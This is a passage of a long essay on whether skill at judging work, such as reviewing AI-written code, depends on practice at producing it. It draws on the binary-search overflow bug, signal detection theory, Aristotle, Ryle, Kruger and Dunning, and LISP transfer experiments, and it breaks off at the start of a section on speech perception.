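# Whether the skill to judge work depends on practice at producing it

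## Judging, producing and what dependence on practice could mean

Editors, auditors, sports judges and managers assess other people's work, and many of them stopped making such work themselves years ago. It is unclear whether a person can learn to spot subtle errors in a kind of work without ever having done it, and whether someone who has learned to spot them keeps the ability after they stop doing the work. *Production* here means making the work oneself, such as writing the program, playing the game or preparing the accounts. *Judging* means assessing work that already exists. A person who regularly judges other people's work but no longer produces any of that kind is *reviewing alone*.

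Programmers have lately joined this group. Gustav Söderström, co-CEO of Spotify, said in February 2026 that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the AI company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering its production software as of May 2026, and that one engineer there had gone five months without writing any. People still approve much of the code that AI writes. In a survey described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of the engineers and managers named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software.

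Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, argues by analogy and offers no measurements. Ekrem imagines the guitarist John Scofield giving up practice and instead telling other players what to play, having them try again until the result is good enough for his next record. Ekrem also imagines an author who stops writing and only reads and comments on other people's prose, most of it machine-made. Ekrem expects that author's writing to decline steadily, which seems likely, but this is a prediction about writing. The analogies leave open whether Scofield, after ten years of listening and correcting, would be worse at hearing a wrong note. The claim in the title rests on little more than a remark that reviewing everything Claude produces will not keep a programmer proficient. Ekrem also suspects that reviewers no longer read half of what they approve. If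 so, that is a lapse of attention, which reviewers could correct by reading the code.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research on automation that long use of AI degrades the abilities needed for oversight. Working programmers disagree. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort through web articles and Reddit threads. One writer they found asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?", while another reports that reviewing AI-written changes itself improves the ability to spot subtle bugs. These are opinions, and the theory that Agarwal and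 colleagues built from them has not yet been tested. But if the second writer is right, people can practice judging code by reviewing it.

### Four jobs within judging

A reviewer who "found a bug" may have done any of several things, and a famous fault in binary search shows how they differ. Binary search looks up an item in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating this on what is left. To find the middle, the usual program adds the lowest and highest positions still being searched and halves the sum. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this line of code is wrong.

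*Detecting* the fault means recognising that the program is faulty at all. Jon Bentley proved the program correct and tested it in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, yet nobody noticed the fault for two decades. Bloch wrote the same fault into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

*Diagnosing* means finding the cause. An ordinary Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the lowest position is 1.5 billion and the highest is 1.6 billion, their sum wraps round to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, and the program crashes when it looks for an entry at that negative position. People who agree that a program is faulty can still disagree about the cause. *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006), a blog post published four days after Bloch's, complained that Bloch had missed the root of the problem, and *A Survey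 of Binary Search* mentions many discussions of whether the fault lies in the algorithm or the integer type.

*Grading* means deciding how good the whole is, faults included. The program's fault shows up only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more. Such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s, so a teacher then could reasonably have given the program full marks, but by 2006 lists that long were common at Google.

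*Repairing*, for a judge, means saying how to fix the work. For the language C, Bloch first proposed adding the two positions and then converting the sum to a type that holds only non-negative numbers. Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing addition undefined, so the conversion came too late. In 2008 Bloch changed the repair to convert each position before adding. His first repair for C was wrong even though he had detected the fault, explained it and judged its importance correctly.

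These jobs may depend on practice to different degrees. Proposing a repair is close to production, since the reviewer has to come up with a line that works, whereas noticing that a line looks odd may take much less practice. Results on detection are therefore weak evidence about diagnosis or repair. Bentley and Bloch had both written binary searches, so the case also shows that producing something isn't enough to make a person see its faults, though it may still be necessary.

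### Three claims about practice

The *acquisition claim* is that a person must have produced work of a kind to become a good judge of it. The *maintenance claim* is that a good judge must keep producing such work to remain one. The weaker *advantage claim* is that producing such work improves a person's judging but is not required for it.

These claims are easy to confuse. One senior engineer told Anthropic that knowing what a right answer should look like came from doing software engineering "the hard way". If everyone acquires the ability that way and then keeps it, as people keep the ability to read, the acquisition claim is true but the maintenance claim is false. A firm's veterans could then switch permanently to reviewing code, but its juniors would still need to write it.

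The maintenance claim could also be true while the acquisition claim is false. Trainees who judged a thousand short programs, and learned after each one whether they were right, might become good judges without writing any programs themselves. Their later job may not give them this feedback, because the faults they miss are found months afterwards by someone else. Writing programs and watching them fail might then be the only way to maintain their skill at judging.

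Both could be false even if producing helps. Suppose reviewers who also write code catch 85 of every 100 faults, those who have never written code catch 80, and the two groups raise equally few false alarms. If the job requires catching 80, producing is useful but not necessary. If it requires 83, the same figures start to make producing look like a requirement, so anyone who says that judges "must" produce needs to say how good a judge has to be. Ekrem's title, read strictly, asserts only that reviewers get worse when they stop producing, which leaves open whether they are still good.

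The claims also need different evidence. People who judge well but have never produced the kind of work they judge count against the acquisition claim, and people who still judge well long after they stopped producing count against the maintenance claim. Neither group tells us much about the advantage claim, which has to be tested by comparing people who differ in how much they produce but are otherwise alike.

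### Two neighbouring questions

For some problems, checking a solution takes far less effort than finding one. Most people will need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm that 83 and 97 are correct with one multiplication. This difference comes from the problem itself, so it holds for a novice and a mathematician alike. It leaves open how people become able to check solutions and whether that ability lasts.

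The gap also varies a good deal between tasks. A quiz on binary search in *Communications of the ACM* gave readers a series of faulty versions, each of which they could refute with a single failing case. Readers then had to argue that another version was correct, which is a different sort of task because no single successful case can prove it. Some engineers at Anthropic give Claude tasks whose results take much less effort to check than to produce. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) describes tasks where checking can be harder. A translator may need more care to fix a fluent but inaccurate machine draft than to translate from scratch, and a bug in plausible code may require a more senior programmer than writing the code would have. If Rajpal is right, reviewing such work is hard for everyone, including people who write code daily, so the difficulty doesn't show that reviewers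 are out of practice.

The other question is why good producers tend to be good judges, where they do. Practice at producing might improve judging, which would be *transfer*, meaning improvement on one task caused by practice on another. But a quick, careful person may be good at both without either skill improving the other, and so may a person who had a good teacher. Bloch recalls Bentley's first algorithms lecture, in which Bentley asked the new doctoral students to write a binary search and then critiqued one attempt in front of the class. Most of the attempts were broken. If a student became a better reviewer that day, the cause could have been writing the search, hearing the critique, or the talent that had earned the student a place on the course. The cause is even harder to identify if firms pick their reviewers from among their best programmers. To separate these explanations, a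 researcher has to change how much people produce, keep their teaching the same, and see whether their judging changes.

### Telling lost skill from a change of habit

Suppose a firm tests a reviewer every year on 200 short programs, 100 of them faulty and 100 sound. A *hit* is a faulty program the reviewer flags, and a *false alarm* is a sound one the reviewer flags. Hits alone are weak evidence of skill, since a reviewer who flagged every program would get all 100. Gan and Gan (2026) therefore count both, using signal detection theory, a standard tool from psychology. Their paper, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, models how checking skill declines when machines do the routine checks.

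The theory treats each program as arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion of sound programs varies in a bell curve around a low average. For faulty programs the average is higher, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer flags every program that arouses more suspicion than some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and so expresses how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound. The *criterion* is the position of the cut-off: how readily the reviewer calls something an error, whatever the sensitivity. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

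d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A reviewer who flags sound and faulty programs at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

| Test result | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 10 | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 |
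| A year later: fewer hits, same false alarms | 60 | 10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 |
| A year later: fewer hits, fewer false alarms | 60 | 3 | 0.25 | −1.88 | 2.13 |
| A year later: same hits, more false alarms | 80 | 24 | 0.84 | −0.71 | 1.55 |

A reviewer who goes from 80 hits and 10 false alarms to 60 hits and 10 false alarms has become worse at telling faulty programs from sound ones. One who goes to 60 hits and 3 false alarms is as good at this as before, but wants stronger grounds before objecting. A manager who counted only the bugs caught would see the same fall from 80 to 60 in both cases. In the bottom row, the same manager would miss a decline in skill, because the reviewer still catches as many bugs as before.

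Reviewers have many reasons to move the cut-off. Someone with fifty changes waiting, or who has found that the machine's code is usually fine, may well let more doubtful cases through. In one of Gan and Gan's simulated organisations, moving the cut-off so that false alarms rise from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no change in skill.

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and a precise estimate needs many test items. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′, the typical size of its chance error, at about 0.25 for a reviewer in their example. With a standard error that large, even the drop from 2.12 to 1.53 would be less than two standard errors of the difference if it came from a single pair of tests, so luck could not be ruled out. A genuine drop in d′ also does not identify its cause, since a reviewer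 who has stopped paying attention will score worse too.

Ordinary workplace records are less informative than this test because nobody knows how many faults reviewers missed. If a firm's reviewers catch fewer bugs than they did when they still wrote code, that alone does not show that they have lost skill. The firm would also have to count how often they now object to sound code.

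## The argument that a good judge must be able to do the work

The argument that judging depends on practice has four premises:

1. Judging a kind of work uses the same knowledge as producing it.
2. People get that knowledge only by producing.
3. The knowledge fades without use.
4. Reviewing alone does not keep it up.

The acquisition claim needs only the first two premises. If judging a program takes the knowledge that writing one takes, and only writing supplies it, then someone who has never written a program cannot judge one well. The maintenance claim doesn't depend on where the knowledge came from, since a person can also forget what they learned from a textbook. It needs the premises that judging and producing share their knowledge, that this knowledge fades, and that reviewing does not stop the fading. Strictly, it also requires that nothing else, such as reading or talking with people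 who still do the work, would stop the fading.

The premises of the maintenance claim are in tension. If judging and producing use the same knowledge, a person who reviews programs every day uses that knowledge every day, and there is no obvious reason for it to fade. Anyone who expects it to fade has to explain why reviewing isn't enough to maintain it. Perhaps reviewing uses only part of what a programmer knows, but then the rest can fade without much harm to reviewing, except in the unusual cases that require it. Or perhaps reviewers lack the feedback that programmers get when their programs crash, in which case a firm might supply it without having them write programs again.

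### Aristotle on music and houses

In the *Politics* (Ellis's translation, 1912), Aristotle asks whether boys should learn to sing and play themselves or listen to others, as the kings of the Medes and Persians did. He wants them to play, because he thinks it "very difficult, if not impossible" to judge well what one cannot do oneself. He says they should play while they are young but may give it up when they are older, since what they learned as boys will leave them able to tell what is excellent in music.

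This is the acquisition claim, or something very close to it, together with a denial of the maintenance claim. Aristotle doesn't say why the ability lasts. The knowledge might last even without use, or decades of listening might preserve it. Someone who gave up both playing and listening for ten years would keep the ability only in the first case.

Aristotle had other reasons for wanting grown men to stop playing music. He thought that playing for pay was unfit for a free man, and he wanted boys to avoid the flute, the harp and the difficult showpieces that performers played in public contests. He asks boys to play only enough to take proper pleasure in good music. He gives no example of a man who stopped playing and still judged well. His example of good judges, one chapter earlier, is the Spartans, who he says judge music accurately without ever having learned it. He mentions them as a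 possible reason for not teaching boys to play, but when he concludes that boys should learn, he doesn't explain how the Spartans could judge well without doing so.

In book III of the same work, Aristotle defends the right of ordinary citizens to elect officials and call them to account. He answers the objection that only a doctor can judge a doctor by arguing that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than its maker, and the host judges a dinner better than the cook.

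The householder knows that the back bedroom is cold in winter, which the builder may never find out. The premise of shared knowledge therefore fails, at least for judging whether a house is good to live in, because that judgement uses knowledge that building doesn't supply. But the householder learns this by living there, whereas a reviewer is usually expected to find faults before the work is used. Aristotle's statement of the objection also raises a problem for the acquisition claim. He mentions people who understand medicine but never practise it, and whose judgement we respect no less than a practitioner's. If they deserve that respect, producing work is not the only way to gain the knowledge needed to judge it.

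### How much Ryle's critic has to know

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) states the premise of shared knowledge most directly. The "competent critic of prose-style, experimental technique, or embroidery", he writes, "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew". Ryle was arguing against the idea that to understand what other people do, we must infer hidden events in their minds from their behaviour; he was not discussing how critics should be trained. In his view, a spectator follows a chess game by knowing how to play chess, without needing a theory of what goes on in the players' minds. He describes doing and understanding as "different exercises of knowledge of the tricks of the same trade".

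Ryle's example is tying a clove hitch. A person who knows how to tie one uses that knowledge not only to tie it, but also to teach it, to criticise a pupil's clumsy movements, and to work out what went wrong in a badly tied knot. These uses include both detecting errors and diagnosing them. Ryle treats putting advice into words as a separate ability. A well-trained sailor boy can tie complex knots and see whether someone else is tying them correctly, but probably can't describe how to do it. Such a boy would detect faults well but might struggle to explain how to repair them.

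Ryle requires only "some degree of competence" and "some mastery", and adds that appreciating a performance takes less skill than giving one. A good drama critic may be a mediocre actor or playwright. An ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's strategy, though never as quickly or surely as the champion. Ryle doesn't say how much competence is enough, so a firm could not use his remark to decide whether its reviewers need one year of programming or ten.

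There is a worse problem with using Ryle to support the acquisition claim. He says that someone who can appreciate the force of Plato's arguments thereby knows how to do part of what Plato could do. If so, anyone who judges well has some of the producer's know-how by definition, even if they have never produced anything. Ryle's requirement that a critic know how to do the work is then trivially true, so it can't show that a critic of embroidery must have spent time sewing. Knowing how is a weaker requirement than having done the work, since a person might acquire the know-how by watching and criticising. Ryle himself says that the spectator learns as the performer proceeds.

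Ryle's argument doesn't support the maintenance claim either. If criticising a knot exercises the knowledge of how to tie it, a retired sailor who inspects knots all day is still exercising that knowledge. His inspections may be too easy to maintain all of it, but that would need separate evidence.

### Johnson's table

Boswell's *Life of Johnson* (1904 edition) includes Samuel Johnson's reply to this sort of argument. James Boswell and two friends, Andrew Erskine and George Dempster, had published a pamphlet attacking David Mallet's tragedy *Elvira*. Dempster then said that they hardly had a right to abuse the play, bad as it was, because neither he nor his friend could write one nearly so good. When Boswell repeated this to Johnson in June 1763, Johnson called it bad reasoning. He said a customer may scold a carpenter for a bad table without being able to make one, because "It is not your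 trade to make tables."

Dempster questioned whether he had the right to complain, and Johnson's answer is also about that right. But a right to complain is of little use to a customer who can't tell a bad table from a good one, so Johnson must also assume that the customer can tell. How far that is true depends on what the customer has to do.

Suppose the table wobbles. Anyone who puts a full cup on it will notice, so detecting this fault takes no carpentry. Finding the cause is harder. One leg may be short, a joint may have worked loose, the top may have warped as the wood dried, or the floor may be uneven. The customer can test the floor by moving the table across the room. Telling whether damp timber or a badly cut joint is to blame takes some knowledge of how people make tables, although a customer might get it from a book or a carpenter.

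Grading a table falls somewhere between noticing that it wobbles and knowing how to repair it. The customer can say whether the table is good to eat at and compare it with other tables, but may have no idea whether it will last. A folded piece of card under one leg will stop the wobble. A customer who asks the carpenter to shorten the other three legs may be asking for the wrong repair if the cause is a loose joint.

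A wobble is also easy to find. A table with too little glue may stand firmly for two years and then fall apart, and a customer who inspects it on delivery has no reason to object. Johnson's example shows that people can judge some faults in work they could not do, but it gives much less reason to think they can catch the subtle faults that firms employ reviewers to find. A playgoer's position also differs somewhat from the customer's, because someone who has seen a hundred tragedies has had a lot of practice at judging them. David Hume had said a few years earlier that critics need this kind of practice.

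### Kruger and Dunning on recognising good work

Psychologists have tested the premise of shared knowledge. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that in many fields the skills needed to do a task well are the same skills needed to recognise whether anyone has done it well. In their example, a person who can't construct a grammatical sentence will also fail to notice when a sentence is ungrammatical. Such people carry a "dual burden", because they perform badly and can't tell that they have.

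The part of their research most relevant to reviewers is a follow-up to a grammar test. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates 20 sentences, each with a part underlined, and asked whether that part was correct or should be replaced by one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later they brought back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter. Each student received five tests completed by other students and estimated how many answers on each were right.

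The students who had done well were better graders. The correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores averaged 0.66, against 0.37 for those who had done badly. Their estimates were off by about 1.8 questions per test, while the weaker group's were off by about 3.5. With 36 students and only five tests each, these figures are rough, and the difference in correlations only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The weaker students still had some ability to judge, since their grades tended to rise with the true scores.

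None of the students in the experiment wrote a sentence. They were sorted into strong and weak by a test in which they spotted errors and picked corrections, which is a form of judging. So the result shows that people who are poor at judging sentences are also poor at judging other people's judgements of sentences. This is evidence that grading answers takes knowledge of the subject, which few people would dispute. To find out whether that knowledge is the same as a writer's, an experimenter would have to measure writing and judging separately, as later researchers have done with programmers.

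### The statistical objection

Most of the controversy concerns a different result, now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the grammar study, the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but guessed they were at the 61st. The top quarter scored at the 89th and guessed the 70th. Kruger and Dunning attributed the low scorers' error to being unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

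Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) trace the main objection to Krueger and Mueller, who in 2002 explained the pattern without assuming any difference in insight. Part of their explanation is *regression to the mean*. Any test score includes some luck, and the people at the bottom have, on average, had bad luck. Their guesses about their own scores don't include that bad luck, so they come out too high. The other part is that people in general rate themselves above average.

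Suppose that everyone, whatever their skill, guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by 22.5. The errors in the grammar study were similar, at 51 and 19 points. Nobody in the hypothetical group has any insight into their own ability, so the lopsided pattern can't show that low scorers have less insight than high scorers.

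McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ran one of the most careful later tests and registered its design in advance. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles in which the solver chooses which of two pieces completes a pattern of shapes. To keep luck from distorting the comparison, they measured skill on 48 puzzles and self-assessment on a separate 90. Participants rated their confidence after each of the 90, which let the researchers calculate two sensitivities for each person, one for telling the right piece from the wrong one and one for telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

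Poor solvers were worse at telling when they had gone wrong; sensitivity on the task and sensitivity to one's own errors had a correlation of 0.66. But they were less confident than strong solvers and used the information they had just as well. Their overestimates came almost entirely from their low scores. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the dual-burden account is false, because a lack of insight did not cause the overestimates.

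Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, reach a different conclusion about the cause. They repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each and compared two mathematical models. In the first, everybody is equally good at telling whether an answer is right, and people's prior beliefs about their own ability pull their estimates towards the middle. In the second, low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. The data favoured the second model. In a separate dispute, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found that people misjudged their own intelligence by similar amounts at every level. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes this finding to how Gignac and Zajenkowski recoded the participants' answers.

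The disagreement matters less to the question of who can judge work than it seems to. McIntosh and colleagues and Jansen and colleagues both find that weaker performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they differ over whether this explains inflated self-estimates. The statistical objection hardly applies to the experiment in which students graded each other's tests, since regression to the mean in a student's own score doesn't explain why that student misjudges someone else's.

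Self-assessment is also a poor proxy for reviewing. People who can see that their answer is wrong will usually change it, so skill at solving problems and skill at spotting one's own errors are almost bound to go together. A reviewer, however, may notice a fault in somebody else's answer without being able to find the right one unaided.

### Ten minutes of instruction

Another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments is relevant to whether people gain this knowledge only by producing work. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, each of which involved choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, if the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other, the correct choice is the A and the 4. Half of the students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a packet that explained how to test such rules,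 while the rest did an unrelated task. All the students then went back and marked each of their own answers right or wrong.

The students with the packet marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, against 6.3 for the others. Among those who had originally scored in the bottom quarter, and had solved almost none of the problems, the averages were 9.3 and 3.5. Both halves had attempted the same ten problems, so the difference came from the packet. These students learned to judge answers well by being taught the method, without first building up a record of solving the problems. One small technique with a definite right answer is very different from a large program, but within that technique the premise that knowledge comes only from producing looks false.

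Kruger and Dunning also limit their thesis to subjects where skill consists mostly of knowledge, such as grammar and logic. Basketball coaches understand the game well but may be unable to dunk, and appraisers of fine calligraphy know that they lack the steady hand to produce it.

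## Shared knowledge: what carries over between writing programs and evaluating them

Some psychologists who study how people learn to program have come close to measuring writing and judging separately, which Kruger and Dunning did not do. They compare writing code with *evaluating* it, meaning working out what the code returns when it runs. This is less than judging, which also involves deciding whether the code is any good. But a reviewer who can't tell what a line does will struggle to see that it does the wrong thing. If judging and producing use the same knowledge, practice at writing code should make people better at evaluating it, and vice versa.

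### Facts and rules

Most of this research tests ACT, a theory of skill by the psychologist John Anderson. In *Skill Acquisition*, Anderson (1985) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. *Declarative knowledge* consists of facts, which a person can use in many ways. *Procedural knowledge* consists of condition–action rules, each of which specifies what to do given a certain goal and situation. Anderson calls these "production rules", but the term does not refer to producing work, and people need the rules for reading as much as for writing.

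In LISP, a programming language built around lists, the function `car` picks out the first element of a list. Applied to the list (a b c), it returns a. That is a fact, and it is equally useful for reading and for writing. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, show that a learner needs two different rules to use it:

| | Evaluating code | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
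| If the goal is | to work out what `car` returns for a list | to get x out of a list |
| and | x comes first in the list | x comes first in the list |
| then | the answer is x | use `car` |

A student working out what `(car '(a b c))` returns uses the evaluating rule. The writing rule doesn't apply, because the student isn't trying to get anything out of a list. In ACT, a rule becomes stronger, and so faster, each time someone applies it successfully. Correctly evaluating a thousand such expressions therefore strengthens the evaluating rule but not the writing rule.

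Beginners have no such rules and rely on facts and general methods, such as copying a similar example. Anderson describes a student who had to write a function that returns the first element of a list. She copied the layout of a textbook function for converting temperatures, including a pair of parentheses that her own function didn't need. More than half of the students who tried the problem on a computer tutor made the same mistake. According to the theory, solving such a problem condenses the steps into a new rule, which then produces the layout directly. On the next problem of the same kind, the students' median number of errors in the layout fell from two to none, and the median time they took to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96.

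The theory predicts that practice at one task will help with another to the extent that the two share rules. Singley and Anderson tested this with text editors. People who switched to an editor that had different command names but worked the same way were almost as fast as people on their third day with it. People who then moved to an editor that worked differently kept only a small advantage over beginners. That advantage apparently came from having learned to read the corrections marked on the page, because people who had spent four days just retyping edited text gained nearly as much.

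Evaluating LISP programs and writing them draw on some of the same facts but, according to ACT, none of the same rules. The theory therefore predicts that practice at one will do little to improve the other, a principle known as *use specificity*.

### Four days of evaluating code

McKendree and Anderson tested this prediction in *Frequency and Practice Effects on the Composition of Knowledge in LISP Evaluation* (1987), and Anderson gives the main results. Students spent four days evaluating short LISP expressions such as `(LIST (CAR '(A B)) '(B C))`. `CAR` takes A from the first list, and `LIST` combines A and (B C) into a new list, so the answer is (A (B C)). On the first and fourth days, the students also solved a few similar problems in reverse. Given (A B) and (B C), for example, they had to write an expression that returns (A (B C)).

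Over the four days, the students' accuracy at evaluating rose from 58% to 85%, and their average time per problem fell from 18.2 seconds to 10.0. Their accuracy at writing went from 71% to 74%.

The experiment may have missed some transfer, however. The students took the first writing test at the end of the first day, after a day of evaluating, so the 71% already included anything that carried over that day. They also wrote their answers by hand, so the experimenters could not tell whether they had become faster at writing.

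The experiment also tested only whether evaluating helps writing, so it doesn't show whether reviewers need to write code. Kessler's 1988 doctoral thesis tested both directions, with one group practising evaluation and another practising writing. Anderson and colleagues report that each group was much better at what it had practised. This shows that direct practice works best, but the group that practised writing could still have improved at evaluating.

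An earlier experiment by Neves and Anderson used a task closer to reviewing. People spent ten days giving the reason for each step in finished proofs, and this did little to help them construct their own. Anderson warns that the sample was very small and the scoring informal. Like the LISP result, this finding supports Ekrem's expectation that people who only review will get worse at producing, or at least will not improve. Neither experiment tested whether people who stop producing get worse at reviewing.

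Skill was also narrow within evaluation itself. McKendree and Anderson showed students some pairs of functions three times as often as others, while keeping the total practice on each function the same. The students took an average of 6.55 seconds to evaluate the frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds to evaluate the less frequent ones. If reviewing code works the same way, an experienced reviewer could still be slow with an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts.

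### More transfer than the theory predicts

Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm (1995), in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, tested use specificity more strictly. They built a computer simulation of the rules needed to evaluate LISP instructions and to write them. They used the rules the two tasks shared to predict how much practice at one would help with the other, then trained people and compared the results with these predictions.

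People transferred substantially more than the simulation predicted. In a final study, Pennington and colleagues traced the extra transfer to declarative knowledge that people had elaborated as they practised. For instance, a student who evaluates `(car '((a b) c))` may notice that the first element of a list can itself be a list, so the answer is `(a b)`, not `a`. The student can use that fact the next time they write a program, even if their rules for writing code are no stronger.

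Pennington and colleagues conclude that researchers had concentrated too much on rules and had overestimated how far knowledge is specific to its use, but they did not find that writing and evaluating programs are the same skill. Anderson and colleagues point out that the experiment also reproduced Kessler's asymmetry, with people doing better in the direction they had practised. The two skills therefore seem to share facts but few rules, at least for short LISP expressions.

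Anderson's later research fits this division. In *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995), students who had first learned Prolog wrote LISP no faster than beginners. They did read the LISP instructions faster, but only in the passages about ideas the two languages share, such as variables and lists.

Teachers of programming have also found transfer from reading to writing. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites studies in which students who practised *tracing* (following a program step by step to see what it does) then did better at writing code, including students who were already good at tracing. This is hard to reconcile with the three-point gain in McKendree and Anderson's experiment. The difference may be because tracing a whole program teaches more new facts than evaluating another combination of the same few functions.

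### How the two directions drift apart

If facts carry over and rules do not, transfer should be greatest early on, when learners rely mostly on facts. Anderson and colleagues tested this with a made-up task, so they could control exactly how much people practised using a rule in each direction. Students memorised eight examples, such as "Skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m." They then learned that each sport followed a rule. The second skydiving session, for example, was always two days later and one hour earlier in the day. Students had to work out the second time from the first, or the first from the second. They practised each rule in only one of these directions until the experimenters began to test it in reverse as well.

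At first the students were about equally good in both directions. After roughly 50 to 60 trials they became faster in the direction they had practised, though the difference was small. On the fifth day of the second experiment, which had 22 students, they took 6.40 seconds in the practised direction and 6.72 in reverse, with error rates of 2.9% and 3.2%.

It isn't clear how quickly people can close this gap. In the second experiment, the difference on the last day was 0.04 seconds for rules that students had used in both directions for three or four days, compared with 0.60 seconds for rules they had started to reverse more recently. This could mean that a programmer who moves into reviewing needs only a little practice in the new direction, but the students had also had less one-way practice with the first set of rules before reversing them. In a third experiment, with 45 participants, the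 gap was about a third of a second for both sets.

By the end of the second experiment, the students could not recall 37% of the examples they had started from, although they were answering 97% of the questions correctly. Evidently a person can keep a skill after forgetting some of the facts behind it. If those facts are the ones that help with other tasks, a veteran's skill might carry over less well than a beginner's. But the students still did well when the task was reversed, so they must have kept some knowledge that worked in both directions.

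In *Diminishing Return in Transfer*, Taatgen notes that researchers generally believe transfer declines with expertise, and models an arithmetic experiment that fits this belief. Three kinds of practice led to similar amounts of transfer after brief training. The kind of practice mattered only after longer training.

So beginners may gain a good deal from either writing or evaluating code, while experts may have two partly separate skills. The claim about experts is an extrapolation, because the people in these experiments practised for days and a senior programmer has practised for years. *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction* (2024) also provides some evidence against it. It analysed students' scores on five programming skills and found that writing code and explaining it became more dependent on each other as students improved. But these students were on an introductory course, and the analysis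 rests on associations between scores, so the more able students may simply have been good at both. The analysis also suggests that students need to be able to trace code before they can learn to write it, which is the reverse of the order we would expect from the acquisition claim.

If experts do have two partly separate skills, the maintenance claim is harder to defend. Programmers who stopped writing code would lose some of their rules for writing it, but they never used those rules to evaluate code, and daily reviewing would keep their rules for evaluating it in use. Their ability to propose repairs would be at greater risk because it is close to writing. Researchers have looked for a similar separation in second-language learners, who can practise either speaking or understanding.

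### What short expressions leave out

A student who evaluates a LISP expression knows exactly what to work out, and the expression contains no fault to find. A reviewer has to decide which cases to consider and compare what the program does with what it ought to do. A reviewer could correctly evaluate the faulty line in Bloch's binary search for a list of ten items, or ten thousand, and see nothing wrong. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to think of trying a list of more than a billion items. None of these experiments shows whether people get that idea from writing programs, from reading them, or from having once seen a similar program crash.

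Recognising errors may be a skill of its own. Anderson describes an experiment with Lewis in which people learned to find their way through a maze-like adventure game. Some found out immediately when they had taken a wrong turn, while others found out only when they reached a dead end. The first group chose more correct moves afterwards, but the second group was better at recognising that they had gone wrong. Anderson suggests that students learning to debug programs might likewise need to make errors, so that they have something to debug. Students make plenty of errors when they write programs, but a teacher could also give them faulty programs that someone else wrote.

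Reviewers at work also use information that these experiments left out. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that they may need to consult discussions, tests and design documents as well as the code. Someone who is excellent at evaluating single lines may still miss that a change conflicts with a decision the team made last month. Field studies of reviewers are better evidence about this part of the job.

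Writing a program also teaches the writer about that program. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students produced code with either an AI coding agent or a chatbot. Those who built a website with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their code and what it was for. A programmer who has an agent write the code may therefore know less about it when reviewing it, even if their general skill at reading code is unchanged.

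## Producing and understanding language

Most programmers learn to read and write code together, so it is hard to find people who can do one but not the other. In language, some people can listen to speech but can't produce it, including children who never manage to speak and adults who lose their speech after brain damage. Researchers can test how well both groups understand speech. They can use the children to test the claim that people need practice at producing work to acquire the skill to judge it, and the adults to test the claim that people need practice to maintain that skill. Understanding speech takes less skill than judging it, but a listener who can't hear the difference between two sounds can't notice when a speaker confuses them.

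### The motor theory of speech perception

The psychologist Alvin Liberman and his colleagues thought that people perceive speech using the knowledge they use to speak, a view known as the *motor theory*. They were trying to explain how listeners recognize a speech sound when its acoustic pattern varies. The "d" in "dee" has a different acoustic pattern from the "d" in "doo", for example, although the tongue does much the same thing in both. According to *Computational Modelling of Tone Perception Based on Direct Processing of f0 Contours*, the theory's supporters concluded that whatever stays constant must lie in the speaker's movements. *The auditory representation of speech sounds in human motor cortex* quotes the theory's claim that listeners perceive "the intended phonetic gestures of the speaker".

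This is a very strong form of the premise of shared knowledge. It predicts that people who can't make the movements of speech will struggle to tell similar words apart, even if their hearing is normal.

### Children who never spoke

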